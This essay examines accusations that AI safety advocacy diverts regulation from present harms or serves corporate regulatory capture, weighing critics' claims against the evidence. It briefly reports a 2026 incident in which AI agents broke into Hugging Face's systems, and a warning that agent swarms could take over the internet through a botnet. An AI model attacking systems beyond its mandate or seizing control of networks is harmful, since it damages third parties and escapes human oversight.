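# Is AI safety advocacy a way to divert regulation? The accusations and the evidence

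## The two agendas and the four claims against safety advocacy

AI safety advocacy is campaigning, research and lobbying aimed mainly at reducing catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The gravest is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Advocates want governments to test and restrain the most capable AI systems before such a disaster becomes possible. Critics accuse them of diverting regulation. This accusation became common in the spring of 2023, after two open letters about extreme risks from AI drew heavy press coverage.

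AI safety advocacy has two groups of critics. Researchers who study the harms of AI already in use, such as discrimination and surveillance, say that talk of extinction draws attention and legislation away from those harms. Opponents of AI regulation say that AI companies spread fear to get rules that favour them.

### Two research communities

The safety community grew out of a philosophical worry, argued by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a machine far more intelligent than humans could escape human control. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this worry into an engineering agenda. The 2016 paper named five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a system's designers measure success), supervision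 of systems that people cannot easily check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Safety researchers now also test models for dangerous capabilities and study their internal workings.

These researchers work at universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Dario Amodei, the first author of the 2016 paper, now heads Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). Careers like his are one reason critics so easily extend accusations against companies to researchers who have never worked for one.

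Much of the AI safety community's money and staff comes from effective altruism, a movement that directs donations and careers by estimated impact. Many effective altruists rank existential risk among their top priorities because human extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) report in *Studying People to Study AI* that scholars have criticised these ties for encouraging ideological sameness and excluding outsiders.

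The AI ethics agenda grew out of older work on technology and society, including critical theory, science and technology studies, and applied ethics. According to Bo and colleagues, it gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Its two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both began in 2018. Their papers cover facial recognition, software that manages workers, data collection without consent, and automated decisions that are biased or that the people affected cannot appeal. Computer scientists write many of these papers, alongside social scientists and lawyers. Policy groups such as the AI Now Institute press for legislation on the same subjects.

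The two fields also explain failure differently. When a system misbehaves, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose interests the objective served and which existing inequalities the system picked up from its training data.

The two agendas lead to different laws. Safety advocates typically want to require frontier developers to test models before release, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was one such bill. According to a summary on the personal site jeanne-s, it called for third-party audits, incident reporting, safety protocols before deployment and protection for whistleblowers. The ethics agenda mostly puts duties on those who use AI on other people. It would bar employers from discriminating when they screen applicants with software,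 limit police use of facial recognition and protect workers against automated management. Because the two kinds of law bind mostly different parties, a legislature could pass both without contradiction. Any conflict between them has to come from competition for legislative time or public attention, or from bargaining.

### How separate the communities are

Many people fit neither description. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotypes, "Ethics" and "Alignment", in order to challenge them. The stereotypical Alignment researcher cares about extinction, regards the problem as technical and thinks the excitement about AI is justified, while the stereotypical Ethics researcher cares about social harm, regards the problem as structural and thinks the excitement is hype. The paper argues that in reality both groups doubt that technology companies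 take responsibility seriously, want robust regulation and support many of the same proposals.

Some differences between the two agendas are real. Safety work leans utilitarian and counts future generations, while ethics work gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues identify differing estimates of probability as one source of the dispute. The safety side expects that uncontrollable autonomous systems will eventually be possible, and the ethics side puts the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. They add that this disagreement contributes to another, over whether people who voice the fear are acting in good faith. Someone who considers an AI takeover close to impossible needs another explanation for why intelligent people keep warning about it, and profit is an obvious candidate.

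Bristow and colleagues also count far more than two camps, including security professionals, open-source developers, investors, libertarians and accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with few legal limits. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) treats accelerationism as a third camp that is needed to make sense of the quarrel between the other two.

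Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety should cover all research aimed at reducing harm from AI. This definition would remove the boundary between the two agendas, since work on bias, privacy and surveillance would belong to AI safety as fully as work on catastrophe. They concede that safety researchers often do not speak or act that way. They care about the label because it affects whom governments treat as experts and consult.

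Bibliographic evidence shows a gap between the two fields, but also some overlap. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But the same method labels 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how papers treat the other field's ideas. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from FAccT and AIES and half from safety research, and had a language model grade nearly all of them from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions. Integration measures how far it joins the two fields' concerns in one framework. Grades of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low on the two scales give four modes.

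| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Treatment of the other field | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Tries to discredit it | 32 |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Ignores it or cites it in passing | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Places its concerns alongside, without debating them | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Argues over differences and builds on shared problems | 59 |

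Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their figure for it includes papers that simply don't discuss the other field, and most technical papers on any subject wouldn't. The grading is also rough. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial only after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own grades.

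Open attacks are rare in this literature but more common in ethics papers, 1.48% of which fall under radical confrontation, compared with 0.34% of safety papers. Häggström, who sympathizes with the safety side, similarly got the impression from his reading that calls for the other side to step back from public attention come overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. Most of the quarrel takes place in opinion columns, blogs and interviews, which the paper count leaves out.

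### Four claims

The distraction claim holds that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. It is directed at safety advocates as a group and at the journalists and funders who follow them, and it doesn't require bad intent from anyone. Roytburg and Miller reason that talent, funding and attention are finite, so whatever goes to improbable catastrophes is lost to people whom AI already hurts. A columnist in The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* applies this to accountability, arguing that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. Häggström objects that these resources may not be fixed, since alarm about extinction could raise interest in AI's effects generally, and some of that interest could reach the ethics agenda. Evidence for the claim would be coverage, grants or hearings on present harms that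 shrink after a wave of extinction warnings, or grow more slowly than they otherwise would have. Slower growth is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same year without the warnings.

The displacement claim holds that safety-focused advocacy has weakened or replaced laws against present harms. Its targets are advocacy groups, their donors and the legislators who bargain with them. A clause on biased hiring tools that sponsors cut to win votes for a frontier safety bill would be better evidence than press coverage, which cannot settle the claim because a legislature can pass a discrimination law that newspapers ignore. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could also displace these laws. A single sentence in a federal safety statute could cancel many state laws on surveillance or employment, which is why the preemption bills in Congress matter to this dispute.

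Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. A standard example is a licence that only established firms can afford. The capture claim, which is aimed mainly at companies, holds that AI companies promote fear of AI to obtain rules of that kind. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, makes a milder version of the claim from the ethics side. She says that public fear of AI has made it untenable for companies to oppose every rule, so they put themselves "in the driver's seat" instead. Evidence for the capture claim would include bill text that a company drafted, or compliance costs that fall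 on its rivals but not on the company itself. If a company lobbied for a rule that cost it more than it cost its competitors, that would be evidence against the claim.

The motive claim adds that somebody intends the effect. It can attach to any of the other three claims, and it accuses particular people, usually executives but sometimes donors or individual researchers. Internal memos or private lobbying that contradict public statements would support it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported on documents of roughly this sort, which showed the company working to weaken European rules while publicly calling for stronger ones. The documents are good evidence that OpenAI's lobbying contradicted its public statements, but much weaker evidence about whether its leaders believe their own warnings.

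Several hostile critics do not make the motive claim. Dossier's commentary against AI regulation, *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, accuses safety advocates of wanting to become permanent gatekeepers but treats most of them as sincere. Bristow and colleagues also acknowledge that well-meaning academics can serve corporate interests unintentionally.

Defenders often answer the claim about motive when critics have made a different one. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander lists three stories about why companies issue warnings (to hype the product, to distract from near-term harms, to capture regulation) and calls all of them clearly false. Two of his main reasons are that independent experts share the concern and that company leaders voiced it before they had companies. Both reasons address whether the warnings are sincere, but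 a sincere warning can still displace a hearing on hiring software.

### Avoiding rules and obtaining them

The accusations can contradict each other on whether safety warnings serve to obtain rules or to avoid them. Sacks complained that Anthropic had produced too much regulation, and held it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state rules that hurt start-ups. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, also speaks of regulatory capture, but she means that companies are trying to avoid rules. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes her as saying that technology leaders market their systems as superintelligent while they lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws.

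Both charges could be true of one company if the rules it seeks and the rules it avoids cover different systems. Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, made the two charges together. She accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two co-authors of asking governments to help OpenAI keep its hold on the market. She also objected to their request that models below "a significant capability threshold" stay free of burdens such as licences and audits. That exemption is evidence that OpenAI sought to avoid regulation, but it is also evidence against the claim that OpenAI sought to shut out start-ups, since a small firm with a modest model would fall below the threshold.

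The two versions predict different behavior from companies. If companies use fear to shut out competitors, they should press for binding rules that small firms cannot afford to follow. If they use it to escape the law, they should prefer pledges and exemptions. Gebru's interview appeared two days after President Trump and AI executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. That outcome fits her account better than Sacks's, because voluntary standards do little to keep competitors out of a market.

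### One act, four readings

Suppose a frontier developer asks Congress to require outside audits of the most capable models. That month, a state legislature considers a bill that would make employers liable for discriminatory hiring software, some of which runs on the developer's models.

A critic making the distraction claim would check the headlines and the hearing schedule to see whether the hiring bill lost coverage it would otherwise have had. The displacement claim depends more on what happens to the bill. If it fails because employers lobbied against it, the call for audits was not the cause. If the federal audit law contains a clause that voids state rules on AI, the link is in the law's text. The capture claim depends on who pays for the audits and who wrote the standard that auditors apply.

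None of those findings would show what the company's executives had in mind. To investigate that, a critic would have to compare the executives' public statements with their lobbyists' requests, as a writer for Tech Policy Press did with an OpenAI policy paper that promised to "keep people first". Even a wide gap would not settle whether the executives invented the danger or believe in it and also wanted the hiring bill to fail.

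## The critics' case that talk of extinction draws regulation away from present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Among other questions, the signatories asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*). By the end of the month more than 2,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. In May, the signatories of a separate one-sentence statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They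 included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field (Goudarzi, 2023).

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks and limits of language models. The paper uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together by probability without grasping what they mean. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected to the letter within days. DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, published their reply on March 31. It contains most of the arguments that ethics critics still use.

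The four researchers agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They listed harms already under way: worker exploitation, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' output. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and called it a dangerous ideology.

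The letter did address some ongoing harms, contrary to their charge that it addressed none. Its first question was whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and its list of policies included liability for harm caused by AI. But it did not mention the workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering a chatbot's outputs, or the artists whose work was used to train it.

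The reply blames the profit motive for the race to build larger models. It alleges an effect but doesn't accuse the signatories of raising the alarm in order to block regulation. Mitchell came a little closer to that accusation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, where she said the letter asserted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", but people can benefit from a narrative without having planned it. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, Musk's foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. The donation makes it fair to ask whose interests the letter served, but it doesn't show that Musk's money influenced the text.

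*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. It added that this image let executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies how outsiders can audit AI systems, made a related case in *The Atlantic* that October, shortly after attending a closed Senate forum with Musk, Altman and other executives. She wanted lawmakers to start with systems that had already failed.

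Much the same exchange reached a larger audience in September 2026. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces that month's news to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that that estimate was "not unreasonable".

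Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) responded with *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list for anxious friends and relatives. Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* with Bender. The three complained that policymakers who should know better were "falling for what is ultimately the narrative of Big Tech". Two weeks later, in the interview in which she accused AI companies of regulatory capture, Gebru told Goodman that the claims of existential risk were overblown.

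The critics propose several ways in which alarm about extinction could weaken protection against present harms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Limited attention

Legislatures and newspapers can give attention to only so many issues, and critics argue that talk of extinction draws it away from present harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes a cautious version of the argument, warning that a focus on rogue superintelligence "could distract regulators" from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Other critics say the distraction has already happened. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) says the safety camp had by then "steamrollered" the public conversation. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, said in a passage quoted by Prospect that rules built around "a future fantasy" would mean giving up on "governing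 the technology in front of us".

In a CNN interview summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru said that talk of autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry leaves algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions in the background. She also worried that officials who treat AI purely as a security matter can take decisions about it out of public debate altogether. Committees that meet in secret would exclude the public even if they had time to consider every subject.

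These are all claims about effect, and most rest on the critics' impression of the news. A recent American bill is an awkward case for them. Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Bender and Hanna mocked on their podcast for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat, introduced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in 2026 to ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share out its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, immigration enforcement and power costs. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the piece, thinks catastrophic risk is a very minor concern in this coalition.

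So in that bill, fear of extinction and economic grievances reinforced each other. But the bill had almost no chance of passing, which makes it better evidence of how politicians combine the two subjects than of what legislatures enact. Researchers have also run experiments on whether reading about extinction lowers people's concern about present harms, but legislators must also divide their limited time between the two subjects.

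### The word "safe" in European law

Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, claims that talk of safety influenced the European Union's AI Act. In *AI Safety* (2024), he compares the draft Act of April 2021 with the European Parliament's announcement of a political deal on it in December 2023. In the draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people and appeared beside health and fundamental rights. The announcement described a law to ensure that AI "is safe". He concludes that safety had become a property of the software, and that the protection of people had arguably "taken a backseat".

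This evidence is weak. He compares a draft law with a press release, and press officers write differently from legislative drafters. The sentence he quotes from the announcement continues with a promise to respect fundamental rights. He also acknowledges that the Act grew out of discussions that predate the alarm and that it sorts AI by level of risk, in a distinctly different tone from the safety debate. To show displacement, he would need to identify a protection that was in the draft but not in the final law.

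His conceptual argument is better. He imagines a program that rejects a woman's job application for reasons that correlate with her sex or race. The program has no bug, so ordinary software testing won't catch the problem. Nobody has hacked it either, so it would pass red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He calls the failure misalignment, a term from safety research, because the program doesn't reflect society's values. The applicant still has to notice and prove the harm, and she can do neither if the program gives no reasons.

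Deepak P would therefore require openness about source code and training data, the objectives built into a system (such as profit or efficiency), and the grounds for each decision. The White House's autumn 2023 order on AI required developers to share safety test results with the government, but this would not have helped the applicant. A company could pass the tests and still sell a discriminatory product under what he calls a "veneer" of safety.

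This argument is mostly about effects. His only comment on motive is that the enthusiasm of technology executives "could be interpreted" as a sign that safety rules don't threaten their dominance. His example shows that safety testing leaves a gap, but a legislature could keep the tests and fill the gap by adding a duty to explain decisions.

### Blame

People who fear that a machine will act on its own may stop asking what its maker did. The *Stochastic Parrots* researchers wrote in the DAIR statement that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They thought that describing a chatbot as a being encourages users to trust it too much and misplaces responsibility for what it does.

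The critics gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bender and colleagues recommend Eryk Salvaggio's essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* as an answer to the idea that the models had "escaped containment". The critics describe the incident as OpenAI running software that attacked another company. Gebru goes further and accuses executives of wanting to escape liability. She told Goodman that they talk up superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". Responsibility for a superintelligence is much less clear than responsibility for a faulty product, which plainly lies with its maker.

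The laws safety advocates ask for, such as California's vetoed SB 1047, don't fit this account well, because they place duties on developers. Public warnings could also hurt a company in court. Negligence depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable, and an executive who has predicted that AI systems will escape human control would find it hard to argue that harm from such an escape was unforeseeable.

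### Authority

Critics also object that the press trusts industry insiders too readily. Prospect describes a prevailing assumption in coverage of Coxon and Hubinger that the people who make the technology must know best. Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which insiders are believed whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and everyone else is put in a "sceptics box". She and Hanna group the two kinds of insider together because both proclaim the technology's power. The 2023 reply went further, arguing that neither executives nor academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" should make the decision, and that migrants at automated borders, gig workers and artists should have a say.

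Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, applies the objection to the slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for in September 2026. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* she said the discussion was partly about "who gets to dictate who slows down", and that large companies were implicitly claiming the right to set the pace for everyone. She worries mainly that this leads to unequal access to the technology, but she also asks why Altman and Amodei don't act on their fears in companies they control. As the co-founder of a smaller firm, she has a commercial interest in who sets the pace.

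Much of the authority in September 2026 belonged to people who had left the companies. Coxon had been a junior employee and was attacking his former employers, and Hinton had resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely. Critics use the same credential. The journalist Gil Duran, for example, introduced Gebru to his podcast audience as "a former Google insider". The critics' stronger point is that skill at building a model doesn't make anyone an expert on labour markets or policing, and hearings with only engineers as witnesses will tend to miss those subjects.

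### Existing law

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, argues that calls for new institutions can make it seem that no law applies in the meantime. She made this argument in *Slippery slop*, just after President Trump and AI executives signed their voluntary accord in September 2026. She lists the laws that already bind AI companies. Product liability covers defective goods, tort law punishes negligence and recklessness, and consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Executives can be personally liable, and Khan wants federal and state enforcers to hold them accountable immediately for the Hugging Face hack.

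Khan criticizes self-policing but doesn't dismiss the danger. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she called the accord "laughably toothless", especially given the serious risks the companies themselves describe. She also wants Congress to require testing of advanced systems and set up independent supervision, as many safety advocates do. She gives the ethics critics a strong point about liability but rejects the idea that talk of catastrophe is a reason to avoid new rules.

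She does allege intent in one place, writing that the bodies Meta set up from about 2018 to govern itself "seemed more intended to forestall government scrutiny" than to restrain the company. She has some separate evidence for this, because jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. That evidence concerns Meta's social media products, so it applies to Anthropic or OpenAI only by analogy.

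Enforcement has also continued despite the talk of extinction. Several judges have allowed suits against AI companies to go past the initial stage, and the FTC confirmed in the week of the accord that it was investigating companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Khan doubts that the agency will be serious while the same executives lunch with the president. That would be a failure of political will, and talk of extinction need not have caused it.

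### Whose danger counts

Meredith Whittaker, who leads the messaging service Signal, makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on attention being scarce. She told *Slate*, in an interview excerpted in Doug Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, that these systems already threaten low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. In her view, acting only on a danger that includes the most privileged person in the world treats harm to these groups as unimportant until he shares it. She says the structure of the argument implies this, though nobody may be saying it "out loud". AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* likewise contrasts the leaders' fears of losing control with economic and physical threats that fall hardest on vulnerable people.

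Advocates can rank extinction first without accepting Whittaker's premise. Their usual reason is the number of people who would die, and that number includes everyone she lists. Her argument is more convincing as a description of how governments behave. Deepak P points out that scholars had been studying fairness and accountability for years before late 2023, when Britain convened 28 nations for a safety summit and Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute. But at least one large government did not wait for the powerful to feel threatened. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the open letters, and its stated concerns included people's health and fundamental rights.

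### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a historical explanation for these priorities in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The older movements look forward to technology that carries humanity past its biological limits, and rationalism here means the online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky. Torres and Gebru, whose own focus was eugenics, explain in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they coined the acronym because figures such as Nick Bostrom had ties to several of the movements at once, and spelling out every connection became unmanageable.

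They argue that engineers cannot properly test the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it has no defined task. Many companies nevertheless treat AGI as an obvious goal, and the critics trace that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, which aimed to breed superior people. They say eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive among those who fund and build AGI. In their account, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders use the language of safety to evade accountability. Most of this argument concerns causes and effects, but "to evade" is a claim about intent, which tracing the history of ideas cannot establish.

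A movement's origins can suggest where to look for bias in its present policies, but they cannot show whether a particular policy, such as an incident-reporting rule, works. If the founders ranked lives by intelligence, a reader might check whether the movement's proposals protect some lives more than others, and the answer would come from the proposals. Researchers now use correlation and regression to detect discrimination in hiring, although Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed those methods, were committed eugenicists.

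The replies mostly object to grouping these movements under one acronym. In 2023, when the acronym was already in circulation, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared it to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored left-wing strands in the same futurist tradition. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that it lumps together people who disagree sharply. The disagreement matters for regulation because some people under the label want to build AGI quickly and others want governments to forbid it. Neither reply addresses the engineering premise that nobody can test AGI for safety, which doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. If that premise is true, it is a reason not to build AGI, and campaigners for a pause would agree.

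### From effect to intention

Many critics infer the purpose of extinction warnings from their likely effect. Techdirt warns that rules written around frightening scenarios would hand AI tools to a small group of supposedly trustworthy companies, then says that the gloom appears to be "just about setting up regulations" of that kind. It draws a comparison with Facebook, whose failures, it says, led to calls for regulation that gave the company more power. The comparison makes a similar outcome plausible for AI but doesn't prove that it is the purpose of the warnings. Prospect attributes both intention and sincerity to technology companies in one paragraph, saying that they "ruthlessly" cultivate a myth of genius and then seem to believe it themselves.

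Gebru makes the boldest claims about intention in a November 2026 podcast interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. She said the warnings carry a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if they don't. She felt that OpenAI and Anthropic had been intensifying their rhetoric because they planned to list on the stock market and wanted defence contracts. She added that they were now using it as an excuse not to list. If her theory fits whether or not the companies list, neither outcome is evidence for it.

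In the same interview, Gebru recalls asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every single human and AI could. This exchange took place long before the listings she mentions, so the listings cannot have caused the fear. They could still explain why companies repeat it more often when they have something to sell. Counting executives' warnings before and after each funding round would help test that.

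## The case that AI companies use warnings to gain favourable rules and sell products

Companies usually complain about regulation, so a company that asks for it attracts suspicion. In September 2026, after several AI executives called for a slowdown, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha replied that the economist George Stigler had addressed this question fifty years earlier. Stigler thought industries often seek regulation because they expect to profit from it.

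### Why a company might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the government's power to coerce people, which no company has, to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought cash subsidies were often a poor choice because new firms would enter the industry and take a share, whereas keeping those firms out protects profits for longer. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since 1938.

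Producers tend to win these contests because they are few and each has a lot at stake, while each consumer loses too little to organise. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson.

Stigler's study of truck weight limits is the closest parallel to AI, because the limits could shield the railways from competition while also serving a respectable public purpose, protecting the roads. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were damaging roads and taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so trucks were less of a threat) and where the roads were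 good. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits between states.

Another ProMarket essay says that Stigler overclaimed with "as a rule". His own evidence also complicates the idea that regulation favours the biggest firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. Stigler explained that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

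Bruce Yandle's 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains how a rule that some businesses profit from attracts public support. While reviewing proposed regulations for the government, Yandle had been surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. His example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The two groups don't have to like each other or even meet. Yandle thought such efforts succeeded most often when the law addressed a serious public concern.

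In this model, bootleggers can profit from restrictions on alcohol sales even if the Baptists are sincere and alcohol is harmful. Critics of AI companies usually cast safety researchers as the Baptists and executives as the bootleggers, but an executive could be both if he sincerely fears his own product and also profits from rules against it.

### What a fixed cost does

Suppose two AI companies each charge $200 a year per customer and spend $150 a year serving each one. The large company has 10 million customers and the small one has 100,000. A new law requires each company to have a yearly safety audit, which costs $10 million regardless of how many customers the company has.

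| Rule | Large company's yearly profit | Small company's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $500 million | $5 million |
| Audit for every company | $490 million | Loss of $5 million |
| Audit only above 1 million customers | $490 million | $5 million |
| Liability averaging $1 per customer | $490 million | $4.9 million |

The universal audit costs the large company $1 per customer and the small one $100. To break even, the small company would have to raise its price from $200 to $250, and most of its customers would probably leave.

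The large company doesn't automatically gain, though. If it took over all 100,000 of those customers, it would earn another $5 million, which is half the cost of its own audit. To come out ahead, it would have to drive out more than two such rivals or use the weaker competition to raise its price by more than $1. This is a problem for the capture claim because Anthropic's strongest rivals include OpenAI and Google, which could easily pay for an audit.

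Conversable Economist (2022) summarises two real examples, from the economist Sam Peltzman, of regulation that burdens small firms more than large ones. Established drug companies can handle the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far better than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, imposed costs that led many smaller banks to close. Laws can have this effect even when they are useful and their supporters are sincere.

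### The accusations of 2023 and 2025

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, some people who feared AI were sincere Baptists, and the bootleggers were executives who would profit if the government protected a cartel of AI suppliers. That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture.

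Open-source models are the best example for these critics. A group that gives its model away may have no sales revenue to pay for an audit, and its model can take customers from companies that charge. But safety advocates also have a reason unrelated to market share to worry about open models, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

Andreessen later claimed that Biden administration officials wanted the cartel he had warned about. In PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), he recalls them predicting "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and telling him not to fund AI start-ups. This is one investor's account of private meetings, and he says he is partly paraphrasing. Even if it's accurate, it doesn't show that warnings from AI companies persuaded the officials.

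According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), David Sacks said on a podcast in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic exaggerated them beyond the evidence because it had "an agenda". In October 2025 he specified the agenda, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said it would really be a government agency that approved models before release.

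Sacks's complaint about the queue adds to the fixed-cost argument, because delays could also hurt start-ups more than established companies. Approval would delay everyone's new models, but an established company could keep selling its old ones while it waited. A start-up waiting to release its first model might have no income.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of their models. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He anticipated criticism, noting that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn accusations of "regulatory capture".

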